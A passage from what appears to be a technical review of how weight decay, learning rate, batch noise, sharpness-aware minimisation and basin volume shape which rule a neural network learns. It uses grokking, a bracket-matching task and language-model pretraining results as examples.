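Replacing each weight in the two-weight model with a product of two factors changes the lowest-penalty zero-loss solution from (1, 2) to (0, 2.5), because the penalty now depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 2.5 for the new solution and 3 for the old one. The prediction on the new input (1, 0) changes from 1 to 0. The training example, the penalty on each weight and the set of functions the model can represent are unchanged. With three factors per coefficient, the penalty on a coefficient c grows as |c|^(2/3),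 which favours a few large coefficients even more strongly.

The same argument works for matrices. If a network represents a matrix W as a product AB, the smallest possible value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 is the sum of the singular values of W. Decay on A and B therefore tends to set the weaker singular values to zero, which leaves a low-rank matrix that responds to only a few independent directions in its input.

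For example, suppose the training data fix three entries of a two-by-two matrix at 1 and leave the fourth open. Weak decay on the entries sets the fourth to 0, while weak decay on the matrix's factors sets it to 1. Decay on the factors favours a small sum of singular values, and the matrix of four ones has singular values 2 and 0, which sum to 2, whereas a 0 in the last corner gives a sum of about 2.24. A value of 1 is a sensible guess if the matrix holds film ratings by viewers with similar tastes, but there is no reason to prefer it if the entries are unrelated measurements.

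In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a · max(0, w·x + b). Doubling a while halving w and b leaves the output unchanged, so weight decay acts on whole neurons much as it acts on a product of two parameters. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer trained by noisy SGD with weight decay. They proved that as the network becomes infinitely wide, training runs to convergence and the noise then goes to zero, the neurons' input weights and biases align along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the training inputs into two groups. Neurons that share a direction can be combined into one, so the infinite network behaves like a finite one.

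The theorem holds for any positive amount of decay and makes few assumptions about the data, but its bound can be very loose. A straight line can separate ten scattered points in a plane into two groups in 45 ways, and the count rises steeply with more points and more dimensions. The bound also limits only how complicated the learned function can be, so two rival rules could both satisfy it.

### Memorising first, generalising later

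The best-studied case of weight decay choosing between two known solutions is modular addition. A network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest form the test set. The network often gets every training pair right early on, while its test accuracy stays near zero. After much more training, test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

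Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training pairs, while the other turns the numbers into angles and adds them, which works for every pair. Raising the network's scores for the correct answers lowers the loss but takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The network therefore does best by relying on the more efficient circuit, which produces higher scores for the same weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

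Varma and colleagues tested this logic in a small simulation with two ready-made lookup tables in place of learned circuits. The switch did not happen when they made the general table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both tables equally quick to learn.

Their account also predicts an effect of dataset size. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while the general circuit doesn't, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical number of examples. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that nearly all of the output came from the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same score, but the general ones didn't.

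More surprisingly, the account predicts that a network can lose a general rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general rule and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell to near zero, even though it contained no new or contradictory examples. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on final test accuracy, as the account predicts, because changing it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Near the threshold, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so some networks should settle at middling test accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 runs did.

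These are good tests, because the vaguer claim that weight decay favours simplicity wouldn't have predicted a collapse at a particular dataset size. But the account depends on weight decay, and grokking can happen without it.

Decay certainly affects the timing. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learned modular addition and multiplication together, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001:

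| Weight decay λ | Steps until addition generalised | λ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | never | – |

For λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the number of steps before the networks switched was roughly proportional to 1/λ, as if they had to go through a fixed total amount of shrinkage first. Without weight decay, none of them switched.

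*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that, in a much smaller model trained on addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked with no decay, 90% with λ = 0.1, and none with λ = 1.0, because the decay was then too strong for the model to learn the task. The best value also depends heavily on the optimiser. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), it was 0.001 for a plain network trained with SGD and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW. A likely reason is that SGD's gradients become tiny once the network fits the training data, so even a small decay has a comparable effect, whereas Adam scales small gradients back up. A λ copied from one optimiser to another may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

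*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why decay usually seems necessary. Training keeps scaling up the scores after the network gets every example right. Once the correct answer's score on an example leads the others by about 17, rounding in the usual 32-bit format erases the wrong answers' contributions. The computed loss for that example is then exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the correct score vanishes. If this happens to enough examples, learning stops before the general circuit has formed.

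Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks that had stayed at chance accuracy on the test data then generalised without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that only scaled up the scores, and the networks generalised with hardly any delay.

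So grokking needs neither weight decay nor shrinking weights, and in these tasks decay partly serves to keep the arithmetic working. This is compatible with the efficiency account, since Varma and colleagues suspected that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits. That would fit its preference for a large margin relative to the size of the weights. Their collapse experiment is still the best evidence that efficiency matters when decay is present. Decay may also help a network keep the general solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that generalised without decay but lost much of its test accuracy with further training. With λ = 0.01, it stayed stable.

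The choice between an L2 penalty and AdamW affects how a network implements the same rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition using Adam with an L2 penalty. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused because the penalty outweighed their weak gradients. When they adjusted each neuron's decay to match its gradient, the network used almost the whole layer and still computed the sum by adding angles.

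The same pattern appeared in a language model with 30 million weights. Adam with an L2 penalty left 24% of the units in its feed-forward layers nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW. A researcher who finds a small, tidy circuit in a network may therefore be seeing an effect of the optimiser rather than a requirement of the task. Unused neurons can also be useful. The arithmetic networks that had them learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for the networks that used every neuron.

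### Weight decay in the bracket task

In modular addition, the general rule is plainly the one designers want. The bracket task has two general rules, equal-count and nested, and Li and colleagues trained their 270 transformers with a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The effect depended on the number of layers:

- With one layer, every model trained with decay learned equal-count. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 judged the test strings by their first symbol.
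- With two layers, decay made models follow the nested rule more reliably.
- With three layers, decay made equal-count more likely.

Weight decay made behaviour more regular. Models with the same number of layers gave more similar answers with decay than without, and the first-symbol rule disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that decay removes rules like this one that are left over from early training, so an engineer who wants to avoid them has some reason to use weight decay.

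But decay didn't consistently favour either of the two designed rules. The way to implement a rule with the smallest weight norm depends on the network's components, and adding a layer changes those. If the nested rule is the intended one, decay helps a two-layer model and harms a three-layer one. Nobody had predicted this from the theory of small norms, and finding it took 270 training runs.

Attention heads that worked against the nested rule were also more common in models trained with decay. Many of the deeper models had these heads, which tracked where a string broke the nesting. Models with such heads usually followed the nested rule, but when Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in models with the most common type of head, those models followed the rule better.

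### Weight decay in language models

Developers usually pretrain language models with AdamW and λ = 0.1. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) traces this value to the GPT-3 paper of 2020. That recipe assumes the model sees most of its text only once and so has little opportunity to memorise it. But high-quality text is becoming scarce relative to computing power, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times.

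Kim and colleagues gave models only 200 million tokens (pieces of words) and let them reread the data. With ordinary decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse on new text than one with 600 million. They then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size:

| Number of weights | Passes through the data | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
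| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were consistently better. The largest weight decay values are about 30 times the usual one. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps when λ = 0.1, and in about 220 steps when λ = 3.2.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the trade-off. In the simplest version of their formula, rereading adds an overfitting cost of

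P × R × N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of weights and U the number of distinct tokens. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%. In a single pass, though, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget, so it pays off only when there is enough rereading. With 250 million distinct tokens, they predicted that it would start to pay at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At roughly three times that budget, the best configuration with strong decay reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text, lower being better) of 20.3, against 23.1 with standard decay.

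Small batches can also give this benefit, without very strong decay. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tuned both batch size and decay for a model with 1.5 billion weights and a billion distinct tokens. With batches of 64 text sequences, much smaller than usual, λ = 0.3 was the best value from the first pass to the last. With batches of 512, tuning the decay mattered much more. Min's explanation is that the noise of small batches already regularises the model. Applying decay to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, gave a further gain, though many recipes exempt them. Kim and colleagues found that when they averaged the outputs of several models, each model needed less decay than it would alone, perhaps because models that overfit in different ways complement each other.

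All of these experiments measure how well a model predicts new text of the same kind. They are good evidence that strong decay limits memorising when data are reused. They didn't test which of several general rules a model had learned, and the bracket task is a reason not to assume that decay favours the intended one.

Engineers also credit weight decay with keeping training stable. In gradient descent, the sharpness of the loss (its steepest curvature) tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hover there, a state called the edge of stability. Along a direction with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, so when S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last.

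Simple theory predicts that decay lowers the limit on sharpness only slightly, to 2/η − λ. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 CIFAR10 images in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*. In a plain ReLU network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80 instead of the predicted 99.98. They argue that pulling all the weights towards zero also pulls the network away from regions of rising sharpness, and that if the pull is strong enough, the sharpness levels off early. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, decay mostly damped the swings around the limit.

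In both types of network, weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness, but training still reached the edge of stability, and the loss rose on some steps. A low sharpness reading therefore doesn't mean that training has become stable. Saether and colleagues used small networks and plain gradient descent for their main results, so their explanation may not apply to language models trained with AdamW.

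### When small weights favour the wrong rule

The norm of the weights depends on things unrelated to whether a rule is right, including the units of the inputs. In the two-weight model, the smallest solution (1, 2) gets 1 of its predicted 5 from the first input and 4 from the second. If the first input is measured in units a tenth of the size, the training input becomes (10, 2) and the smallest solution becomes about (0.48, 0.10), which gets 4.8 of the 5 from the first input. Similarly, a misleading cue with a large, clear signal needs only small weights, so decay will favour it over a subtle feature that needs large ones. Fine-tuned language models can have a similar problem, since a change that makes a model misbehave everywhere can be smaller than one that confines the bad behaviour to a single topic.

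Too little data has the same effect. Below the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues identified, the memorising solution has the smaller norm, so changing λ doesn't help, but adding examples does.

To see whether weight decay favours a shortcut, an engineer can train several models at each of a few decay values λ, including zero, and compare them on inputs where the rival rules disagree. If the answers change with λ while the score on ordinary inputs stays the same, decay is helping to choose the rule, and the comparison shows which rule it favours. Memorising is easier to detect because it produces a gap between training and test accuracy. If a model that once generalised starts to memorise, its test accuracy falls while its training accuracy stays perfect, which is worth watching for when fine-tuning on a small dataset.

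A change to the architecture can sometimes remove a shortcut more directly than weight decay does. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that a transformer learning modular addition relied on the overall size of its internal signals while memorising. Stronger weight decay and a normalisation step before the feed-forward layer each made it generalise sooner. The normalisation step rescales the signals to a standard size, which makes that shortcut unavailable.

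### When decay only changes the step size

Normalisation creates a different difficulty for weight decay. If a network rescales a layer's output to a standard size, doubling all the weights in that layer doesn't change the function the network computes. Weight decay therefore can't favour a simpler function by shrinking those weights.

It still affects training, because the gradient in such a layer is perpendicular to the weights and each step makes them slightly longer. The step adds η²‖g‖² to their squared length, where g is the gradient, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². When the two balance, the weights turn at each step by an angle of about

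η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

With SGD at a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling either η or λ doubles the angle. In these layers, weight decay is mainly a second control on the effective step size.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) found that AdamW rotates the weight vectors of different neurons at similar rates, whereas Adam with an L2 penalty rotates some much faster than others. The paper suggests this is a key reason AdamW works better. Under AdamW, the weights settle at a length proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so when the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, the weights shrink and the gradients grow. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lowers λ in proportion to the learning rate to prevent this, and reports steadier weights and gradients.

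Some of the benefit of strong decay in language models may also come from the step size. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed λ, so their comparison can't separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and λ together, which makes it less likely that strong decay was only compensating for a badly chosen learning rate.

An engineer can find the affected layers by doubling one layer's weights in a trained network and checking whether the outputs change. If they don't, the engineer can retrain with decay switched off in that layer and its learning rate adjusted so that the weight vector changes direction as fast as it did before. If the retrained networks follow the same rule about as often as those trained with decay, then decay was acting through the step size, and the engineer can tune the learning rate instead.

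## Searching for flat minima

The learning rate also limits the sharpness of the solutions that training can settle in. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Since the 1990s many researchers have believed that flat minima, which are solutions with low sharpness, do better on new data than sharp ones. If they are right, an engineer could favour good solutions by searching for flat minima, without knowing what rules the network might learn.

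### Why a flat solution might be a simple one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced flat minima as connected regions of solutions where the loss is nearly constant, as Josz recounts in *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025). They preferred such regions because of description length, the number of bits it takes to write a model down, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises. In a flat region the weights can be rounded without harming the fit, so the model has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler.

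For example, moving one weight a distance δ from the bottom of a valley with curvature h raises the loss by about hδ²/2. If we tolerate a rise of 0.001, the weight can be off by 0.1 when the curvature is 0.2, but only by 0.01 when it is 20. The sharper solution needs one more decimal digit for that weight, or about 3.3 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that a short description needs the minimum to be equally flat for every weight, which a single sharpness value doesn't capture.

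The idea gained influence when Keskar and colleagues studied batch size in 2016. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts their finding that SGD with large batches reached sharper minima and did worse on new data, while small batches consistently led to flatter minima. This is a correlation, and batch size affects more than sharpness. Geiping and colleagues also showed, in full-batch experiments, that small batches are not essential for good test accuracy.

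### The learning rate sets a ceiling

Along a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a solution by 1 − ηh. Training can therefore settle at the solution only if h is below 2/η, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the same limit. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance by −0.9, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

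This limit explains the edge of stability, which Cohen and colleagues demonstrated in 2021. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the loss in their runs fell steadily until the sharpness reached the limit, then went up and down but still fell over time. Gradient descent in these runs moved towards sharper regions until the learning rate stopped it, which is why larger steps give flatter solutions.

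Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD, "batch sharpness" settles at 2/η. This is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The sharpness of the full training loss is generally smaller, so it stays below 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that random batches can make the loss oscillate for other reasons, so a jagged loss curve doesn't show that batch sharpness has reached 2/η.

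### Noise is strongest where the ground is steep

The structure of SGD's noise makes sharp solutions especially unstable. With a squared loss, each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. Weights that strongly affect the output therefore get the noisiest updates, and the loss is also steepest along those weights. The noise grows with the error, so an update that increases the loss makes later updates noisier.

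Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, turned this into a bound on the solutions where SGD can stay:

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(b/μ₀)

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues), b is the batch size, and μ₀ is a lower limit on how strongly the noise lines up with the steep directions, relative to the loss. The bound holds because, near a solution, noise alone multiplies the expected loss at each step by at least η²μ₀‖H‖²/b. If that factor exceeds 1, the expected loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves the solution.

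With η = 0.1 and μ₀ = 1, the bound on the Hessian's Frobenius norm is 100 for a batch size of 100 and 20 for a batch size of 4, however many weights the network has. Full-batch gradient descent requires only that each eigenvalue stay below 20, which would allow a Frobenius norm of up to 20,000 in a network with a million weights.

The theorem assumes a squared loss, a solution that fits every example exactly, a network that behaves linearly in its weights near that solution, and an alignment that never falls below μ₀. Wu, Wang and Su proved a form of this alignment for linear networks and for models that train only a last layer on random features, and measured it in other networks. When they found sharp minima with gradient descent and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, SGD escaped to a region of high loss within about ten steps. In image networks trained on CIFAR10 without explicit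 regularisation, the bound held and became tighter as batches got smaller.

Stability can distinguish between perfect fits, unlike the implicit penalties from step size and batch noise. SGD would remain at a sharp perfect fit only if it landed there exactly. But the bound only rules out solutions, so if networks below the limit can learn either of two rival rules, it does not predict which one SGD will reach. Wu, Wang and Su also leave open how the Frobenius norm relates to performance on new data.

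### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020 to search for flat solutions directly. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that worst point exactly would be too slow, so SAM approximates it. For each batch:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Step uphill to a nearby bad point, w̃ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
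3. Compute the gradient at w̃.
4. Go back to w and apply that gradient there: w ← w − η∇L(w̃).

For small ρ, this amounts to adding a penalty of ρ‖∇L‖ to the batch's loss. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

SAM often improves accuracy on images. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained a standard image network on CIFAR10 with ten seeds per setting. SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. The gain was smaller, from 88.6% to 90.8%, when they also rotated and cropped the training images at random. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SAM raised accuracy by 2.6 points without rotation and cropping and by 0.8 points with them.

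For language models, the benefit so far is less forgetting during fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained small models with SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them on new material. The SAM models had a similar or worse loss after pretraining, but they forgot less. In models with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining by about 0.5 for AdamW and about 0.1 for SAM, at equal performance on the code. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so slower training doesn't explain the advantage.

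They also trained OLMo-2-1B, a public model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM version forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, and degraded 40% less when they stored its weights with only 4 bits each. Using SAM only late in training kept the extra computation small. In the smaller models, larger learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, even where they raised the pretraining loss.

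These results have a simple explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small Δ from a point where the gradient is close to zero, the original loss rises by about half of ‖Δ‖² times the curvature in that direction. The same movement therefore raises the original loss less when the curvature is lower.

### SAM and shortcuts

A designer who intends a particular rule will care more about whether SAM keeps a network from relying on shortcuts. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested this on datasets where two features predict the label and one is easier to learn. After training, they fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the network's internal representations, using data in which the two features were no longer correlated. The probe's error shows how well the network represents each feature.

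SAM reduced the error on the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1% on celebrity photographs, from 12.7% to 10.2% on images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, and from 21.8% to 19.7% on pictures of birds against land or water. The drop on the bird pictures was about as large as the variation between seeds.

Springer and colleagues explain this without appealing to flatness. In a toy problem with an easy feature (a line) and a hard one (a spiral), SGD classified everything correctly but represented the spiral poorly. A simplified SAM learned both. Its uphill step shifted the last layer's weights so that the hard feature counted for relatively more in the next gradient. This gave more influence to examples that the easy feature already handled but the hard feature got wrong, and it increased the effective learning rate for the hard feature. Imitating these two effects without SAM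 gave the same improvement. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) supports part of this explanation by proving that SAM is less prone to simplicity bias than gradient descent in a small image network, especially early in training.

A network can learn a better representation of the harder feature without using it. The digit-and-vehicle networks of Vasudeva and colleagues made little use of what they had learned about the vehicles. SAM may give engineers better features for retraining a network's last layer, but that retraining still needs examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. SAM also has no information about which feature the designers intended. In the bird pictures, the harder feature was the background, which a bird classifier should ignore.

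### One function, many sharpnesses

There is a basic objection to using sharpness to judge what a network has learned. Take the loss ½(ab − 1)², where the model multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply it by 1, so they compute the same function on every input. At any point with ab = 1, the Hessian is

[b², 1; 1, a²]

and its largest eigenvalue is a² + b². The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

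Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that scaling a ReLU network's weights up in one layer and down in another can make the network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes. High sharpness therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a bad rule.

The difference in sharpness still affects training. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is five times the limit. Sharpness helps predict where an optimiser can settle and how much a change to the weights will harm the model, even though it can differ between two models that behave identically.

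### Measures that ignore rescaling

Defenders of the flatness hypothesis replied with measures of flatness that rescaling can't change. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights in one layer. In the toy model, the curvature along a is b², and multiplying by a² gives (ab)², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Removing this flaw didn't settle whether flatness predicts generalisation. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues concluded in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that even measures without it are not good indicators in modern settings. They found clear correlations within some narrow groups of models, such as one type of image network on CIFAR10 with a particular way of altering the images, but not across all their models.

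Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained networks with a penalty that pushed them away from flat solutions. On CIFAR10, accuracy on held-out images stayed at around 60%, compared with 78% for the best ordinary training. When they removed the penalty partway through and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered. They concluded that relative flatness is probably necessary for good generalisation. But encouraging extra flatness adds little, which they take as a sign that SGD already favours flat solutions.

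To save computation, Han and colleagues' penalty uses an upper bound on relative flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that this bound can change even when the network's predictions don't. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and adding the same amount to every score, such as changing (2, 1) to (5, 4), leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such shifts don't affect the exact measure, but they can increase the bound without limit. In 45 paired tests, a single training step with the penalty made the predictions of equivalent networks diverge, while a corrected version kept them matched.

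In Opazo's longer runs, the penalties also suppressed generalisation on CIFAR10, substantially and reversibly. The experiment doesn't show that flatness was the cause, because the penalties also act on weights that don't affect predictions.

The CIFAR10 results of Mason-Williams and colleagues are harder to square with the hypothesis. In this table, a higher relative-flatness score means a sharper solution, and disagreement is the share of test images on which networks trained with different seeds give different answers:

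| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Disagreement | Relative-flatness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 72.0% | 58.6% | 28.2% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 28.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 16.8% | 75 |
| Altered images | 88.6% | 68.8% | 12.1% | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 6.9% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and SAM made networks sharper by this measure. SAM trains a network to keep its loss low after one small step uphill, which need not reduce every kind of curvature.

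Confidence may account for part of this pattern. With the usual classification loss and two classes, curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. That product is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A network can therefore look flatter just by becoming more confident on its training examples, without changing any of its answers. The unregularised networks fitted nearly all their training images, so they could easily have become very confident on them.

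In another experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, so the experiment did not compare good models with bad ones, but the solutions still became sharper as the gap narrowed. A preference for flatness could therefore count against an intended rule that has to make fine distinctions.

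Researchers are still proposing new measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure correlates strongly with generalisation. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) estimates the gap between training and test performance from a kind of count of the Hessian's significant directions, and finds the estimate reliable when models aren't overly confident. These measures may turn out to predict test performance better, but even a perfect predictor would be of limited use in the bracket task, where scores on familiar strings don't reveal which rule a model follows.

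### Flatland

Galli and colleagues made gradient descent take the largest steps that still let it converge. At each iteration, their method doubles the step size until the loss would rise beyond a set tolerance, or halves it if the first try is too large. They trained several types of image network on 5,000 images at a time and found that many runs quickly reached a very low sharpness and stayed at exactly that value.

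The sharpness was 2/K, where K is the number of classes (0.2 for ten classes), and Galli and colleagues proved that it can't go lower in their setting. Their loss averages the squared errors of the K outputs, and each output has its own bias, a constant added at the end. The second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is always 2/K. These second derivatives lie on the diagonal of the Hessian, and the sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which can't be smaller than any diagonal entry because the matrix is symmetric.

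Runs that reached this floor early, often within 100 steps, stopped learning, and their accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons output practically zero, so the hidden layers received almost no gradient. The remaining gradient mostly adjusted the final biases. The loss curved downwards in some directions at these points, so they weren't minima.

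Other runs stayed slightly above the floor and often reached low training loss and high test accuracy. Since training with step size η tends to hold the sharpness near 2/η, a step size of K would force it down to 2/K. Galli and colleagues therefore capped the step size just below K, and runs that had been stuck now trained successfully.

A network that ignores its input is extremely flat, because changing most of its weights does nothing. The result rules out minimising sharpness as a goal in itself, but it doesn't refute the original hypothesis, which concerns networks that already fit their training data. Galli and colleagues caution against comparing sharpness between points with different training losses, and note that larger experiments are needed to confirm the gains in test accuracy.

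### Flatness and the intended rule

Among networks that do fit the data, the flattest solution can still be the wrong one. In the plain two-weight model with training input (1, 2) and half the squared error as its loss, every solution has a sharpness of 5, so flatness expresses no preference. If each weight is a product of two factors, the sharpness depends on the solution. It is lowest when the two factors are equal in size, and then equals 2(|w₁| + 4|w₂|). With a correct answer of 5, three of the solutions compare as follows:

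| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sum of absolute weights | Lowest sharpness | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | **2.5** | 20 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | **10** | 5 |

Weight decay favours the first solution, while a preference for flatness favours the last, (5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.15, the stability limit is 13.3, so gradient descent could settle at (5, 0) but at neither of the others. That solution ignores x₂, so it is the wrong one if only x₂ matters. Which solution is flattest also depends on the units of the inputs. If we measure the second input in units four times as large, the training input becomes (1, 0.5), and the solution that uses only x₂ becomes the flattest.

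Another difficulty on real tasks is that sharpness is calculated from the training loss. The bracket models weren't trained on strings such as `())(`, so their answers to those strings don't affect the measured sharpness. Han and colleagues state that flatness supports generalisation only if the training examples, as the network represents them, are representative of the data it will be used on. The bracket models don't meet that condition, because the strings that distinguish the nested rule from the equal-count rule were deliberately left out of training.

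Flatness is more useful where a team expects the weights to change. A late phase of SAM can help a model keep what it has learned when developers compress it or fine-tune it further, but the model would keep unintended rules as well as intended ones. A team that wants to use SAM against a known shortcut can test its effect as it would test weight decay, on inputs where the shortcut fails.

Sharpness also describes the loss only very close to one point, and usually only in the direction where it rises fastest. A minimum could be sharp in one direction while the rule it implements still occupies a large share of weight space. Measures of basin size, such as local volume, try to estimate that share.

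## Comparing the basins of rival solutions

When two rival solutions fit the training data equally well, many researchers expect training to find the one with the wider basin. The word "wide" has at least three meanings here, and a solution can be wide in one sense and narrow in another:

- **Low sharpness:** the loss rises slowly even in the steepest direction.
- **Large low-loss volume:** the weights around the solution that also have low loss fill a large share of weight space.
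- **Large basin of attraction:** training reaches the solution from many starting points.

The sharper of two solutions can have a much larger basin by volume. For example, a model with 100 weights might have one solution where the loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, and a rival where the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 99. Measured by its largest curvature, the rival is 100 times as sharp. The width of the low-loss region in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. The rival's region is therefore 10 times narrower in one direction and 10 times wider in the other 99, so its volume is 10⁹⁸ times larger.

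Volume and attraction can also favour different solutions. Suppose a model has one weight, initialised at random between 0 and 10, and the loss peaks at 8. To the left of the peak, the loss slopes gently down to a narrow minimum, where it is low over a width of only 0.1. To the right, it drops to a flat region of width 1 with the same low loss. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the narrow minimum from 80% of starting points. Guessing weights at random from the same range until one has low loss would end in the flat region ten times out of eleven.

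### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that training with SGD resembles guessing weights at random until they fit the training data. Under their volume hypothesis, SGD finds solutions that do well on new data mainly because those solutions take up more of weight space. The architecture would then largely determine which solution SGD finds, because it determines how much of weight space each solution takes up.

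Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate several versions of the idea. In the strong version, training picks weights with a probability density proportional to

ρ(w) e^(−L(w))

where ρ is the distribution of starting weights and L is the loss. This is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from starting with ρ and reweighting every setting of the weights by how well it predicts the data. If training worked like this, only volume could favour one of two solutions with equal loss.

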